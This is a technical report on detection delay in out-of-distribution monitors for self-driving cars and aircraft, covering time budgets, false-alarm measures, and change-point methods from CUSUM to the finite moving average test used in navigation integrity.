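# Detection delay in out-of-distribution monitoring of self-driving cars and aircraft

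## Detection delay and the time a vehicle has to react

Self-driving cars and automated aircraft increasingly rely on learned controllers, which are neural networks that handle perception or steering, alone or as part of a larger system. Nobody can confidently predict how such a network will behave on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the examples it was trained on. A common safeguard is a monitor, a second program that reads the same sensor data and raises an alarm when the inputs no longer resemble the training data. The alarm triggers a fallback, a safe action such as stopping or handing over control. Detection delay is the time from the change in the inputs to the alarm, during which the vehicle keeps moving under a controller that may be wrong.

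*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists rain or fog beyond the maximum that designers anticipated as a source of covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for any given input the same. In November 2026, Waymo suspended its driverless cars in the San Francisco Bay Area during heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The company announced that fallback for a whole fleet, but an onboard monitor has to trigger one for a single car within seconds.

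*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a braking system simulated in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car approaches a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 m away. One neural network estimates the distance from camera images 20 times a second, and a second learned component controls the brakes and is meant to stop the car 1 to 3 m short of the one ahead. The training images covered rain from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100, and the network's mean error in testing was 0.56 m. In a run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 m and the car hit the one ahead. The simulated rain affected only the images, not the tyres' grip, so the misread distance caused the crash.

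The monitor computes a novelty score for each image, which measures how much the image differs from the training data. In one version, a network trained only on light rain compresses and reconstructs the image, and a poor reconstruction suggests something new. Ordinary scenes sometimes score high too. In one light-rain run, the network reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, and the score stayed high until the car had passed the sign. An alarm on every high score would be useless, so the monitor has to collect several observations first, which takes time.

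### The time budget

The total delay has four parts: the lag before the monitored signal exists, the observations needed as evidence, the computing time, and the reaction, which runs from the alarm until the fallback has made the vehicle safe. The condition for a useful alarm is

signal lag + evidence + computing + reaction < time to the hazard.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng, 2023) describes a perception module that runs at 10 frames a second and repeatedly misses an object. If the monitor catches the error too late, full braking can no longer prevent the collision. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that every monitored condition should have a required response and a deadline. Car makers already take this approach to electronic faults. The ISO 26262 standard defines a fault tolerant time interval, which is the minimum time from a fault to a possible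 hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*).

In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's runs of the rain example, the car is travelling at 26.9 m/s and is 97.6 m from the stopped car. The following estimate of its time to react is this report's own and assumes that it can brake at 8 m/s². Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff*, give the stopping distance as v²/2a + vL, where v is the speed, a the deceleration and L the delay before the brakes act. The first term is 26.9²/16, or about 45 m, which leaves about 52 m. The car covers that distance in 1.9 s, or about 38 camera frames, which must include signal lag, gathering evidence, computing and any braking delay.

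The same calculation can be expressed in terms of the condition above. At constant speed the car is 3.6 s from impact, and its braking distance equals 1.7 s of travel at that speed.

The 1.9 s is sensitive to road grip and to when the shift occurs. Real rain also makes the road slippery, and if the car can brake at only 5 m/s², braking takes 72 m and the time left before it must brake shrinks to 0.9 s. Suppose instead that the car is already slowing gently, at the steady rate that would stop it in seven seconds, and the rain becomes too heavy two seconds into the manoeuvre. The car is then doing 19 m/s with 51 m to go, and about 1.5 s remain before it must brake hard. Because a fixed allowance cannot account for these differences, some later systems compute the deadline on board from the vehicle's state.

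For some signals, waiting for the data takes all the time the vehicle has to react. A camera image can be scored for novelty as soon as the computer has processed it. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) instead monitors the errors of a network that forecasts where other vehicles will go, and those errors can't be measured until the vehicles have moved. If a forecast reaches three seconds ahead (an illustrative figure), its full error becomes available three seconds later, which is too late in the braking example, however good the detector is.

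Designers have the most control over the part of the delay spent gathering evidence. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the statistical theory, illustrates the choice with a noisy signal whose mean rises by a tenth of its standard deviation at sample 500. The example uses CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of the evidence for a change and resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative. With an alarm threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 samples after the change, which is one second at 60 samples a second. A threshold of 1 would detect the change much sooner, but it also causes a false alarm at sample 112, before the change has happened.

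Judging each observation alone would save this time but cause more false alarms. On three sets of recorded driving data, Guo and Su set every detector to catch 95% of the OOD cases. Methods that scored each moment separately then flagged 57 to 78% of the normal cases, compared with 24 to 61% for methods that accumulated evidence. Even 24% is a high false-alarm rate for a system that brakes on an alarm.

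Waiting for repeated warnings before intervening can also lead to a collision. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a simulator study of supervising driving networks while they run, includes a comparison monitor that intervened only after three consecutive warnings. In one encounter with a pedestrian, the warning did not last for three updates, so the monitor never intervened and the car hit the pedestrian.

### Counting false alarms

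A false alarm is an alarm raised when no shift has occurred, and studies count false alarms in three ways that give very different numbers. The rate per frame is the share of normal frames that set off an alarm. The probability per drive is the chance of at least one false alarm in one complete run, or episode. The mean time to false alarm (MTFA) is the average time a detector runs on normal data before it raises an alarm. Xie and colleagues call the MTFA the average run length and define the false-alarm rate as its reciprocal.

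If frames are independent, a false alarm rate of p per frame at f frames a second gives an MTFA of 1/(pf) seconds, and the chance of at least one false alarm in n frames is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 20 frames a second, a rate of 1% per frame means one false alarm every 5 s on average, and a 76% chance of at least one during a seven-second approach to a stopped car. A designer who accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm in an hour's drive needs an MTFA of about 100 hours, or one false alarm in some seven million frames. These conversions are also the author's own arithmetic. Successive camera frames are far from independent, so real false alarms tend to come in bunches and the formulas give only rough estimates.

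Depending on the settings, Cai and Koutsoukos counted between zero and two false alarms in 108 normal episodes, which they describe as very few. If every episode lasted about seven seconds, like the normal run they plot, the 108 add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. By this report's calculation, even a count of zero is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about one false alarm every four minutes. A test of this size can rule out very frequent false alarms, but it can't show that they would be rare enough for people to tolerate on a commute.

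In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, whether each five-second window of short driving clips was normal. In its best configuration, the model caught 51 of 66 hazards and wrongly flagged 84 of 180 normal windows. A new window began every two seconds, so the model raised a false alarm about every four seconds of normal driving. They propose requiring the model to flag a hazard several times in a row before the car hands over to its fail-safe system. At the intended rate of one to two answers a second, each further answer adds 0.5 to 1 s of delay.

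### Measuring delay

Mean delay is the average time from the change-point, the unknown moment at which the distribution of the monitored signal changes, to the alarm. A low mean can hide dangerously long delays. A detector that needs 0.5 s in nine cases out of ten and 4 s in the tenth has a mean delay of 0.85 s, well within the 1.9 s of the braking example, but one car in ten would still crash. The average may also leave out missed changes. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compute their own delay measure only over detected changes and warn readers to also look at the share of changes detected.

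Theorists prefer the worst-case average detection delay (WADD), which is the largest expected delay over all possible change-points and all possible histories of observations before the change. The history matters because a run of very normal-looking data can leave a detector as far from its threshold as it can get. Xie and colleagues consider WADD pessimistic for this reason. However, WADD still averages over the observations that arrive after the change, so a small WADD does not guarantee that any particular alarm will meet a deadline.

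Lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure it warns of. It equals the time from the change-point to the failure minus the detection delay, so a slow detector can give a long lead time if the failure comes much later, and a fast one can give none if the failure comes too soon after the change. Lead time is more useful than detection delay to a driver or a fallback system, but measuring it requires an experiment in which something fails.

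All the delay measures require knowing when the shift began, but rain increases gradually. In Cai and Koutsoukos's simulations, the rain level starts between 0 and 10 and rises by 0.1 to 0.5 units per frame. They count the delay from the frame in which the level passes 20, the edge of the training data, and report averages of 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1.0 s. That choice is reasonable, since the network was trained on rain levels below 20. But the rain takes at least 20 frames to reach that level, so counting from the start of the rise would roughly double every reported average, or increase it even more, for the same detector.

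Other fields have not settled where to start measuring the delay for a gradual change either. Cerqueira and colleagues measure detection time from the start of the change but count the permitted delay from its end. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020), which concerns office workflows, notes that the literature had no definition of mean delay for gradual changes, and measures it from the end. A delay figure for a gradual shift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the experimenters put the onset, and in data from real roads the onset is usually unknown. Gradual changes also take longer to detect. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) found longer delays than for abrupt changes with every method tried, because a gradual change is small at first.

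### Evidence delay and computing latency

In the driving literature, "latency" usually means the third part of the budget, computing time, and particularly the controller's. To measure how much of it a car can tolerate, Weng and Yun delayed each command from a single-camera driving network by a fixed time. They tested four routes in two simulated CARLA towns with three levels of traffic, with 12 runs for each configuration. With up to 100 ms of added delay, 92 to 100% of runs reached their destination and 0 to 25% had a collision. At 150 ms, collisions rose sharply, to 58% of runs for one version of the network. At 200 ms, 83 to 100% of runs had a collision, and at most one run in twelve finished the route.

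Accumulated errors are a more likely cause of such a steep rise than extra stopping distance, since even at 26.9 m/s a car covers only 4 m in 150 ms. Each steering and braking command responds to a scene that has already passed, and the errors build up. However, for delays of 100 ms and above, Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between decisions to match the delay, so at 200 ms the network made five decisions a second instead of 20. Outdated commands and less frequent commands therefore both contributed to the rise, in unknown proportions.

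The 150 ms figure is also specific to this network in these towns. It agrees well with *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), in which simulated remote lane keeping was stable with a 75 ms delay in the camera picture, unstable by 150 ms and in widespread collapse by 225 ms. The driving model in *SWIFT* (2026) tolerated delay better, succeeding in 372 runs with no added delay, 344 at 100 ms, 110 at 500 ms and 6 at 1,000 ms. In *SWIFT* too, the interval between decisions grew with the delay.

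A monitor can take longer than 150 ms to gather evidence because it runs beside the controller and does not hold up its commands. Latency in the controller delays every command of the drive, whereas a monitor that needs a second of evidence delays the response only once, after a shift. In the braking example, there is time for a full second of evidence, but a 200 ms lag in the controller might cause a crash even on a dry, familiar road. A faster chip shortens computing time, but it does not shorten the wait for a detector that needs 20 more camera frames.

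When a monitor and a controller share a processor, the monitor's run time can also delay the controller. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) studied this in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, with an OOD detector running on the same hardware as an emergency-braking network. A longer run time can make the detector more accurate, but it slows the braking network, and a detector that misses its deadline gives no protection. Choosing the settings of the detector and the network together cut the estimated risk by up to 42.3% compared with the braking network alone, at the same average hardware load.

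Computing time used to be a small part of the delay. Cai and Koutsoukos's faster detector took about 2 ms per image, though the most thorough version of their slower one took 75 ms, longer than the 50 ms between frames. Large general-purpose models have made computing time a major part of the delay. Runwal and colleagues cut their vision-language model's time from about 25 s per frame to about half a second, but this comes on top of the five seconds of video in each window. In *AutoAgent0*, the median request for a recovery decision took 4.36 s with GPT-6 Astra, 4.69 s with Opus 5 and 8.89 s with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, all more than twice the 1.9 s in the braking example. The supervised cars in that study had fewer collisions, but the simulator was paused during each request, and *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that the gains do not show that supervision would protect a car on a real road with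 the same delay.

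## 1954 to 1998: the theory of detecting a change as quickly as possible

The statistics behind these monitors began in factories with the control chart, which Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced in the 1920s. An inspector plots each measurement of a product and raises an alarm when one falls outside fixed limits. An alarm on a single high novelty score works the same way. Both methods ignore earlier readings, so ten slightly high readings in a row count for no more than one. In their survey *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) warn that this can make the detection delay unacceptably long when the change is small.

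Suppose, for example, that a monitor receives 10 novelty scores a second. In normal conditions the scores are independent and have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a shift raises the mean to 1. If the designer accepts one false alarm an hour, or one in 36,000 scores, the alarm threshold must be 4.03. After the shift, each score has a probability of only 0.0012 of exceeding that threshold, so the alarm takes about 820 scores on average, or 82 s. If the designer accepts only one false alarm in a thousand hours, the threshold rises to 5.43 and the mean delay to about six hours.

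According to Xie and colleagues, no other method with the same false-alarm rate is more likely than Shewhart's chart to catch a change on the observation at which it occurs. This is useful when the shift is so large that one observation is nearly enough to reveal it.

### Page's running sum

In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive observations. His method, CUSUM, updates one number W with each observation x:

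W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log(g(x_t)/f(x_t))), starting from W_0 = 0,

and raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold b. Here f is the probability density of the observations in normal conditions and g is their density after the change. The logarithm (natural, here and below) of g/f is positive when the observation is more likely under g and negative when it is more likely under f.

In the Gaussian example, log(g/f) is x − 0.5. Scores of 0.2, −0.4, 1.7, 0.9 and 1.3 give successive W values of 0, 0, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4. None of these scores is unusual for normal data, but the last three together are some evidence of a change.

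The sum tends to fall before the change and rise after it because the average of log(g/f) changes sign. After the change its average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(g‖f) = ∫ g(x) log(g(x)/f(x)) dx,

which is the mean evidence for the change in one shifted observation. It is zero if f and g are the same distribution and positive otherwise. Before the change the average is −D(f‖g), which is negative for the same reason. For a Gaussian whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, both divergences equal δ²/2. With δ = 1, the sum therefore loses half a unit per observation on average before the change and gains half a unit afterwards.

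Without the reset to zero, an hour of normal data would take the sum about 18,000 units below its starting point, and it would need roughly another hour to climb back after a shift. The reset limits how much normal data can delay the detection of a later change. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of Michèle Basseville and Igor Nikiforov's 1993 textbook, traces the idea to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a wartime method for testing batches. Wald's test accumulates the same evidence until it favours one hypothesis or the other. Page restarted the test whenever it favoured "no change" and stopped the first time it favoured "change". The chapter also describes CUSUM as a sliding window of random size, because the sum covers only the observations since the last restart.

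### The logarithmic trade-off

The threshold b controls both false alarms and delay. Its effect on false alarms can be derived from the product of the ratios g/f from some starting observation onwards. On normal data each ratio has a mean of 1, since ∫ f·(g/f) dx = ∫ g dx = 1, so the expected next value of the product equals its present value. This makes the product a martingale, and a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative reaches e^b with a probability of at most e^−b. After each restart of the sum, normal data therefore has at most that probability of reaching the threshold before the next restart. A false alarm takes at least e^b restarts on average, so the MTFA, counted in observations, is at least e^b.

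After the change, the sum gains D(g‖f) per observation on average and needs about b/D(g‖f) observations to reach the threshold. Setting b to log(MTFA) gives the first-order law:

mean delay ≈ log(MTFA) / D(g‖f).

In the Gaussian example with one false alarm an hour, log 36,000 is 10.5 and D is 0.5, so the delay is about 21 observations, or 2.1 s. With one false alarm in a thousand hours, the delay rises to about 35 observations, or 3.5 s. Each tenfold cut in false alarms adds only 4.6 observations to the delay. The table compares CUSUM, tuned to each shift, with a threshold on single scores, at 10 observations a second and one false alarm an hour.

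| Rise in the mean (standard deviations) | Mean delay, single-score threshold | Mean delay, CUSUM (first-order law) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,800 observations (8 min) | 84 observations (8.4 s) |
| 1 | 820 observations (82 s) | 21 observations (2.1 s) |
| 2 | 47 observations (4.7 s) | 5 observations (0.5 s) |
| 3 | 7 observations (0.7 s) | 2 observations (0.2 s) |

Adding up evidence helps most when the shift is small. Even with CUSUM, however, halving the shift quadruples the delay, because the divergence depends on the square of the shift.

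These figures ignore second-order terms, which add or subtract a few observations. The bound e^b also understates the MTFA. With b at log 36,000, a standard approximation for random walks gives an actual MTFA of more than six hours. If the designer lowers the threshold until false alarms come once an hour, the mean delay drops from 21 observations to about 18. For one false alarm every thousand hours, it drops from 35 to about 31.

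For a vehicle, the spread of delays around the mean matters more. In the hourly example, the mean delay is 2.1 s and the standard deviation is about nine observations, so delays of 3 s are not rare.

Detection delay can vary widely between single runs, as two published examples show. Xie and colleagues plot a run in which a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was detected after 60 samples. That delay was short by chance, since at their threshold of 2 the same approximation gives a mean delay of about 250 samples and a false alarm about once in a thousand samples. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a run in which a related method took around 500 samples to detect a shift of the same size.

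No method can do much better than the first-order law when false alarms have to be rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee sketch the proof. Suppose a detector often raises its alarm soon after the change, with total evidence V well below log(MTFA). Observations that carry evidence V are only e^V times as likely after a change as in normal conditions, so normal data would trigger the same alarm too often to meet the required MTFA. A designer who wants a shorter delay has to accept more false alarms or find a signal that shows the shift more clearly or provides more independent observations per second.

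### Shiryaev, Lorden and Moustakides

Page wanted a scheme that was easy to run on a factory floor, and he did not prove that it was optimal. Such a proof needs a definition of "best", which is hard to choose because the delay depends on when the change happens and no detector is best for every change-point. A detector that performs well for a change at observation 10 may do worse for one at observation 10,000.

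Albert Shiryaev solved the problem in 1963 by treating the change-point as random. He assumed that, if the change has not yet happened, it occurs at the next observation with a fixed probability ρ. The monitor can then use Bayes' rule to update p, the probability that the change has already occurred. It first allows for a change since the last observation, p' = p + (1 − p)ρ, and then weighs the new evidence:

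new p = p'·(g/f) / (p'·(g/f) + 1 − p').

With ρ = 0.01 and p = 0, a score of 1.5 in the Gaussian example has a ratio g/f of 2.7 and raises p to 0.027. Shiryaev proved that stopping as soon as p exceeds a fixed level gives the shortest mean delay for a given probability of a false alarm, as Karunamuni and Zhang recount in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*. Setting the level at 1 − α keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most α, because 1 − p is the chance that nothing has changed.

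Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated this rule on the shift of one standard deviation, with ρ = 0.01. When they cut the false-alarm probability by a factor of 100, from about 0.00056 to 0.0000056, the mean delay rose from 18.6 to 27.6 observations. The first-order law for Shiryaev's rule, which adds a small term for the prior to the divergence, predicts the same increase of nine observations. Both simulated delays were about four observations longer than the law predicts, so it predicts the increase in delay more accurately than the delay itself.

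ρ is hard to set for a vehicle because nobody has a reliable figure for how often a car will meet conditions missing from its training data. A quality engineer, by contrast, may know how often a machine goes out of adjustment.

In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) did not use a prior. He fixed a minimum MTFA and looked for the detector with the smallest WADD, the worst-case average delay. He proved that CUSUM achieves this in the limit as false alarms become rarer. CUSUM's sum is never below zero, and a higher sum when the change arrives shortens the delay, so the mean delay is longest when the sum starts from zero. Engineers can therefore estimate CUSUM's WADD by simulating a change at the first observation.

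Fifteen years later, Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM has the smallest WADD of any detector at every false-alarm rate, not only at very low ones. The proof covers a version of CUSUM that resets the sum just before adding each new observation instead of just after, but the two versions cross a positive threshold at the same moment.

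Pollak proposed a milder criterion in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985), which averages over the observations before the change instead of assuming the worst ones. This criterion favours the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, a close relative of CUSUM and the limit of Shiryaev's rule as ρ goes to zero. The procedure updates R_t = (1 + R_{t−1})·g/f and raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold B. On normal data R_t − t is a martingale, so the average time to a false alarm equals the average value of R at the alarm, which is at least B. When false alarms are rare, the procedure's delay follows the same first-order law as CUSUM's.

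Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a later result by Moustakides that helps in choosing between the criteria. In it, an opponent picks the moment of the change to make the delay as long as possible. Lorden's criterion, WADD, fits an opponent who can see the monitor's observations, and Pollak's fits one who knows only how well the detector performs on average. Shiryaev's involves no opponent, because the change-point follows a known distribution. The timing of heavy rain doesn't depend on the state of a car's monitor, so WADD overstates the typical delay in bad weather. It is better suited to deliberate tampering with the sensors.

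All three criteria concern average delay, so CUSUM's optimality does not guarantee that it is the detector most likely to raise an alarm before a car has to brake.

### When the shifted distribution is unknown

CUSUM needs g, the distribution after the change. A designer can collect normal data, but rarely knows in advance what OOD inputs will look like.

The simplest response is to guess g. A CUSUM tuned to a rise of one standard deviation gains x − 0.5 per observation, so its average gain is the true rise minus 0.5. If the true rise is 0.6, the sum gains an average of 0.1 per observation and takes about 105 observations to reach the threshold for one false alarm an hour. A CUSUM tuned to the true rise would take about 58. If the true rise is 0.4, the sum drifts downwards even after the change, and only a chance run of high scores can set off an alarm. Guessing too small a shift is safer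 because larger shifts still push the sum upwards, but the alarm comes later than it would with the correct guess.

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) replaces the guess with an estimate. It assumes that g belongs to a family of distributions f_θ, where θ might be the new mean. At each moment n it tries every possible change-point k and every θ, and keeps the best-fitting combination:

G_n = max over k ≤ n and θ of the sum of log(f_θ(x_i)/f(x_i)) for i = k, …, n.

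For a Gaussian mean, the best θ is the average of the observations since k, so the calculation checks whether any recent stretch has an average too far from normal for its length. Lorden showed that, for a broad class of distributions, the GLR has the same first-order delay as a CUSUM set in advance to the true θ. Not knowing the shift therefore adds relatively little delay when false alarms are rare. A related method that averages over θ with fixed weights, instead of picking the best value, has the same first-order delay.

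The GLR generally takes more computation than CUSUM, which stores only one number, because it has to check every possible change-point. After an hour at 10 observations a second, there are 36,000 of them, and each new observation adds another.

In 1998, Tze Leung Lai proposed checking only for change-points within the last m observations. He proved that such window-limited tests have the same first-order delay as tests without the limit, if the window is long enough. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Window-limited tests can raise an alarm before shifted data fill the window, because they search it for the best-fitting change-point. A plain average over the same window would dilute the first shifted observations with older normal ones.

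The window length sets a limit on the shifts that the test can detect reliably. After a change, a window of N observations holds about N·D of evidence, and this has to reach log(MTFA). For a Gaussian mean the smallest reliably detectable shift, in standard deviations, is therefore about

δ = √(2 log(MTFA)/N).

With one false alarm an hour at 10 observations a second, a one-second window can reliably detect shifts down to about 1.45 standard deviations, a five-second window down to 0.65, and a twenty-second window down to 0.32. Smaller shifts still set off occasional alarms, but only when random variation pushes the evidence over the threshold, so the delay grows steeply as the shift shrinks, as it does for a threshold on single scores. A short window therefore speeds up the computing but doesn't help detect small shifts sooner, and it may leave the monitor almost unable to detect them.

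Lai also replaced the fixed MTFA with a limit α on the probability of a false alarm within any stretch of m observations. This is closer to the chance of a false alarm per drive, which matters more to passengers. When the possible shift is fully specified, a threshold of log(2m/α) is enough to meet the limit. For example, a limit of one in a thousand for any five seconds (m = 50) gives a threshold of 11.5. After a shift of one standard deviation, the detection statistic reaches that threshold in about 23 observations, well within the window.

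Later research has weakened the assumption of a known family. *Quickest Change Detection with Post-Change Density Estimation* (Liang and Veeravalli, 2023) estimates the new distribution from the observations in the window, assuming only that it is smooth enough to estimate. The method needs no examples of shifted data in advance, and its tests also achieve the first-order delay in the limit of rare false alarms. That limit allows time to gather the observations the estimate needs, but a car with two seconds to react may not have enough time to gather them.

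The opposite approach is to specify a range of possible shifts, find the one that is hardest to detect, and run an ordinary CUSUM against it. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that this robust test can be much faster than the GLR for some shifts at moderate false-alarm rates, and it needs only one running number. It loses some speed on shifts that are easier to detect than the hardest one. Robust tests have since appeared in driving research, and work on the theory continues, for example in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026).

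### Assumptions that sensor streams strain

The basic theory assumes that the change is abrupt and lasting. If the mean score in the Gaussian example instead climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over two seconds, the CUSUM tuned to a rise of 1 does not start to grow on average until the mean passes 0.5, one second into the climb. The mean delay, counted from the start of the climb, is about 3.6 s, compared with 2.1 s for an abrupt change. A short disturbance may end before the sum reaches the threshold.

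The theory's simplest form also assumes independent observations. Successive camera frames show almost the same scene, so a CUSUM that treats them as independent will count much of the same evidence repeatedly. Lai's results cover dependent data, but they require the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones, which is hard to obtain for a camera.

Normal data are plentiful, which makes the assumption that f is known look the safest. Veeravalli and Banerjee defend it by arguing that changes are rare and leave time to learn what normal looks like. Even so, small errors in f can make false alarms much more frequent. If the designer sets the threshold at log 36,000 and the mean score on an ordinary but unfamiliar street is 0.3 instead of 0, the sum loses only 0.2 per observation instead of 0.5. The random-walk approximation used above then gives an MTFA of about two minutes,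 when the designer expected at least an hour. An unusual but harmless neighbourhood could cause these false alarms even if the car's neural network handles it well.

Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, studied the case in which normal behaviour is not fully known. He began by reversing the usual problem, fixing the delay for a given shift and then making false alarms as rare as possible. This suits a vehicle because its speed and surroundings determine how long it can wait for an alarm.

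In the braking example, the car had 1.9 s, or 38 frames, before it had to brake. The first-order law can be used to calculate the MTFA that this delay allows, which depends strongly on the size of the shift. If the frames were independent and the shift raised the novelty score by one standard deviation, 38 frames would supply 19 units of evidence on average, allowing an MTFA of e^19 frames, or about 2,500 hours. With a shift half as large, they would supply 4.75 units, and the MTFA would fall to about six seconds. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the detector can use the whole 1.9 s to gather evidence and that it only has to meet the deadline on average.

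## 1976 to 2018: alarms with a deadline in aircraft and cars

Nikiforov (2024) explains in *Reliable detection of unknown transient change profile by the FMA test* that mean delay is a sensible measure for a factory, because a machine goes out of adjustment many times and the average delay determines the cost. An aircraft coming in to land gets only one attempt. If the crew needs the alarm within six seconds, an alarm after seven is as bad as none, and fast alarms on other flights do not make up for it.

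### Monitoring prediction errors

Aircraft also posed a problem that Page's factory did not, because speed and altitude change constantly in normal flight and a faulty reading may look ordinary. Willsky and Jones (1976), in *A generalized likelihood ratio approach to the detection and estimation of jumps*, used a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the next measurement from earlier ones and a model of how the system moves. Their test checks the residual, the actual measurement minus the predicted one. If the model is right and nothing has failed, the residuals are independent, with a mean of zero and a known variance. They therefore fit the assumptions of change-point theory, even though the measurements themselves change constantly.

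Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, sets out the steps. Each type of fault leaves a characteristic pattern in the residuals, its signature, which engineers can calculate in advance. For every type of fault and every possible starting time, the monitor compares the signature with the residuals since that time. With a single sensor, it computes

d = Σ ρ_j r_j / V,  a = Σ ρ_j² / V,  ℓ = d²/a,

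where r_j is the residual at step j, V is its variance and ρ_j is the signature of a fault of size 1. The ratio d/a estimates the size of the fault, and ℓ measures the evidence for it. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest ℓ exceeds a threshold, and the combination that produced it indicates what failed and when. This is the GLR applied to residuals. It needs only one Kalman filter, so engineers can add it to a system that already has one.

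The monitor has only a short time to detect some faults. Suppose a filter tracks a slowly drifting quantity and corrects its estimate by 30% of each residual. If the sensor suddenly starts reading too high by b, the average residual is b at first, then 0.7b, then 0.49b, because the filter moves its estimate towards the false reading. The information a never exceeds 1.96/V, and 88% of that comes from the first three readings, so if the monitor misses the fault early on, later readings hardly help.

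Willsky's method, like Lai's later tests, searches only a sliding window of possible starting times. Willsky notes that designers often also require ℓ to stay above the threshold for some time, to reduce false alarms.

### A permitted risk of being late

Satellite navigation added an explicit deadline, the time-to-alert. In this field, integrity means the ability to warn users in time when they should not rely on the system. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS* (Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues, 2017) defines integrity risk as the probability that a threat is present and no alarm comes within the time-to-alert.

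According to Nikiforov, the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) performance requirements specify the time-to-alert and the permitted probabilities of missing that deadline and of a false alarm during a reference period, which is the length of one phase of flight. The time-to-alert depends on equipment delays, the crew's reaction time and the largest acceptable position error. In his landing example, the time-to-alert is 6 s, the reference period is 150 s and the vertical error limit is 20 m. The Philippine aviation authority, CAAP (2023), has adopted ICAO rules that apply to the navigation signals combined with a receiver assumed to be fault-free.

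*Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection* (Egea-Roca, Guépié and colleagues, 2022) adds typical probabilities to the same example. The monitor may raise a false alarm in at most 2 of 100,000 approaches and miss the deadline for at most 8 of 10,000 faults. The false-alarm limit corresponds to an MTFA of about 87 days of continuous operation. At the usual rate of one reading a second, the monitor has six readings to detect a fault.

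If a monitor cannot meet both limits, the system marks it unavailable. Engineers therefore must calculate the risk of a late alarm before anyone relies on the monitor.

### Minimising missed deadlines

Bakhache and Nikiforov (1999), in *Reliable detection of faults in navigation systems*, proposed a performance criterion for such requirements and applied it to GPS. A related paper, *Reliable detection of faults in measurement systems*, describes a user who sets the probability of failing to detect a fault within a given time. It also argues that a fault matters only if it makes the output unacceptably wrong, and that users may regard an alarm for any other fault as a false alarm.

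This approach became known as transient change detection. *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes* (2012) counts every late detection as a miss, and Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2017), in *Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile*, use the same criterion. Among all detectors whose probability of a false alarm in any m successive observations is at most α, they look for the one that minimises

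the maximum over ν of P(T ≥ ν + L | T ≥ ν),

where ν is the change-point, T is the time of the alarm and L is the number of observations before the deadline. The change itself may last longer than L observations, since anything after the deadline has no effect on the result.

If L is 1, the best detector is Shewhart's threshold on single observations, as Moustakides proved in 2014. For longer deadlines, Guépié and colleagues started from a CUSUM limited to the last L observations and gave each window length its own threshold. One threshold applied to the evidence in the latest observation, another to the evidence in the last two, and so on up to L. They then looked for the thresholds that minimised an upper bound on the probability of a miss. The best thresholds for all windows shorter than L turned out to be infinite, which left only one test:

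raise an alarm when the sum of log(g/f) over the last L observations reaches h.

This is the finite moving average (FMA) test. Short windows can raise an alarm sooner, but an earlier alarm is no better under this criterion. They also cause additional false alarms, so the designer would have to raise the full window's threshold to stay within the false-alarm limit.

For a rise in the mean of Gaussian readings, the FMA test simply compares the sum of the last L readings with a fixed threshold. The designer does not need to know the size of the rise. The probability of a miss is at most

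Φ(z − δ√L),

where δ is the rise in standard deviations, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x, and z is the level that such a variable exceeds with a probability of about α/m. In the landing example z is 5.15, and the bound meets the limit of 8 in 10,000 for faults of at least 3.4 standard deviations.

Egea-Roca and Guépié's team compared this with a test that divides the readings into blocks of three and decides at the end of each block. The block test meets the limit only for faults of at least 4.7 standard deviations, because a fault that begins late in one block leaves time for only one full block before the deadline. By the same kind of calculation, a threshold on single readings meets the limit only for faults of at least about 5.7 standard deviations. The smallest fault that a monitor can reliably catch determines how large a position error the crew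 has to allow for.

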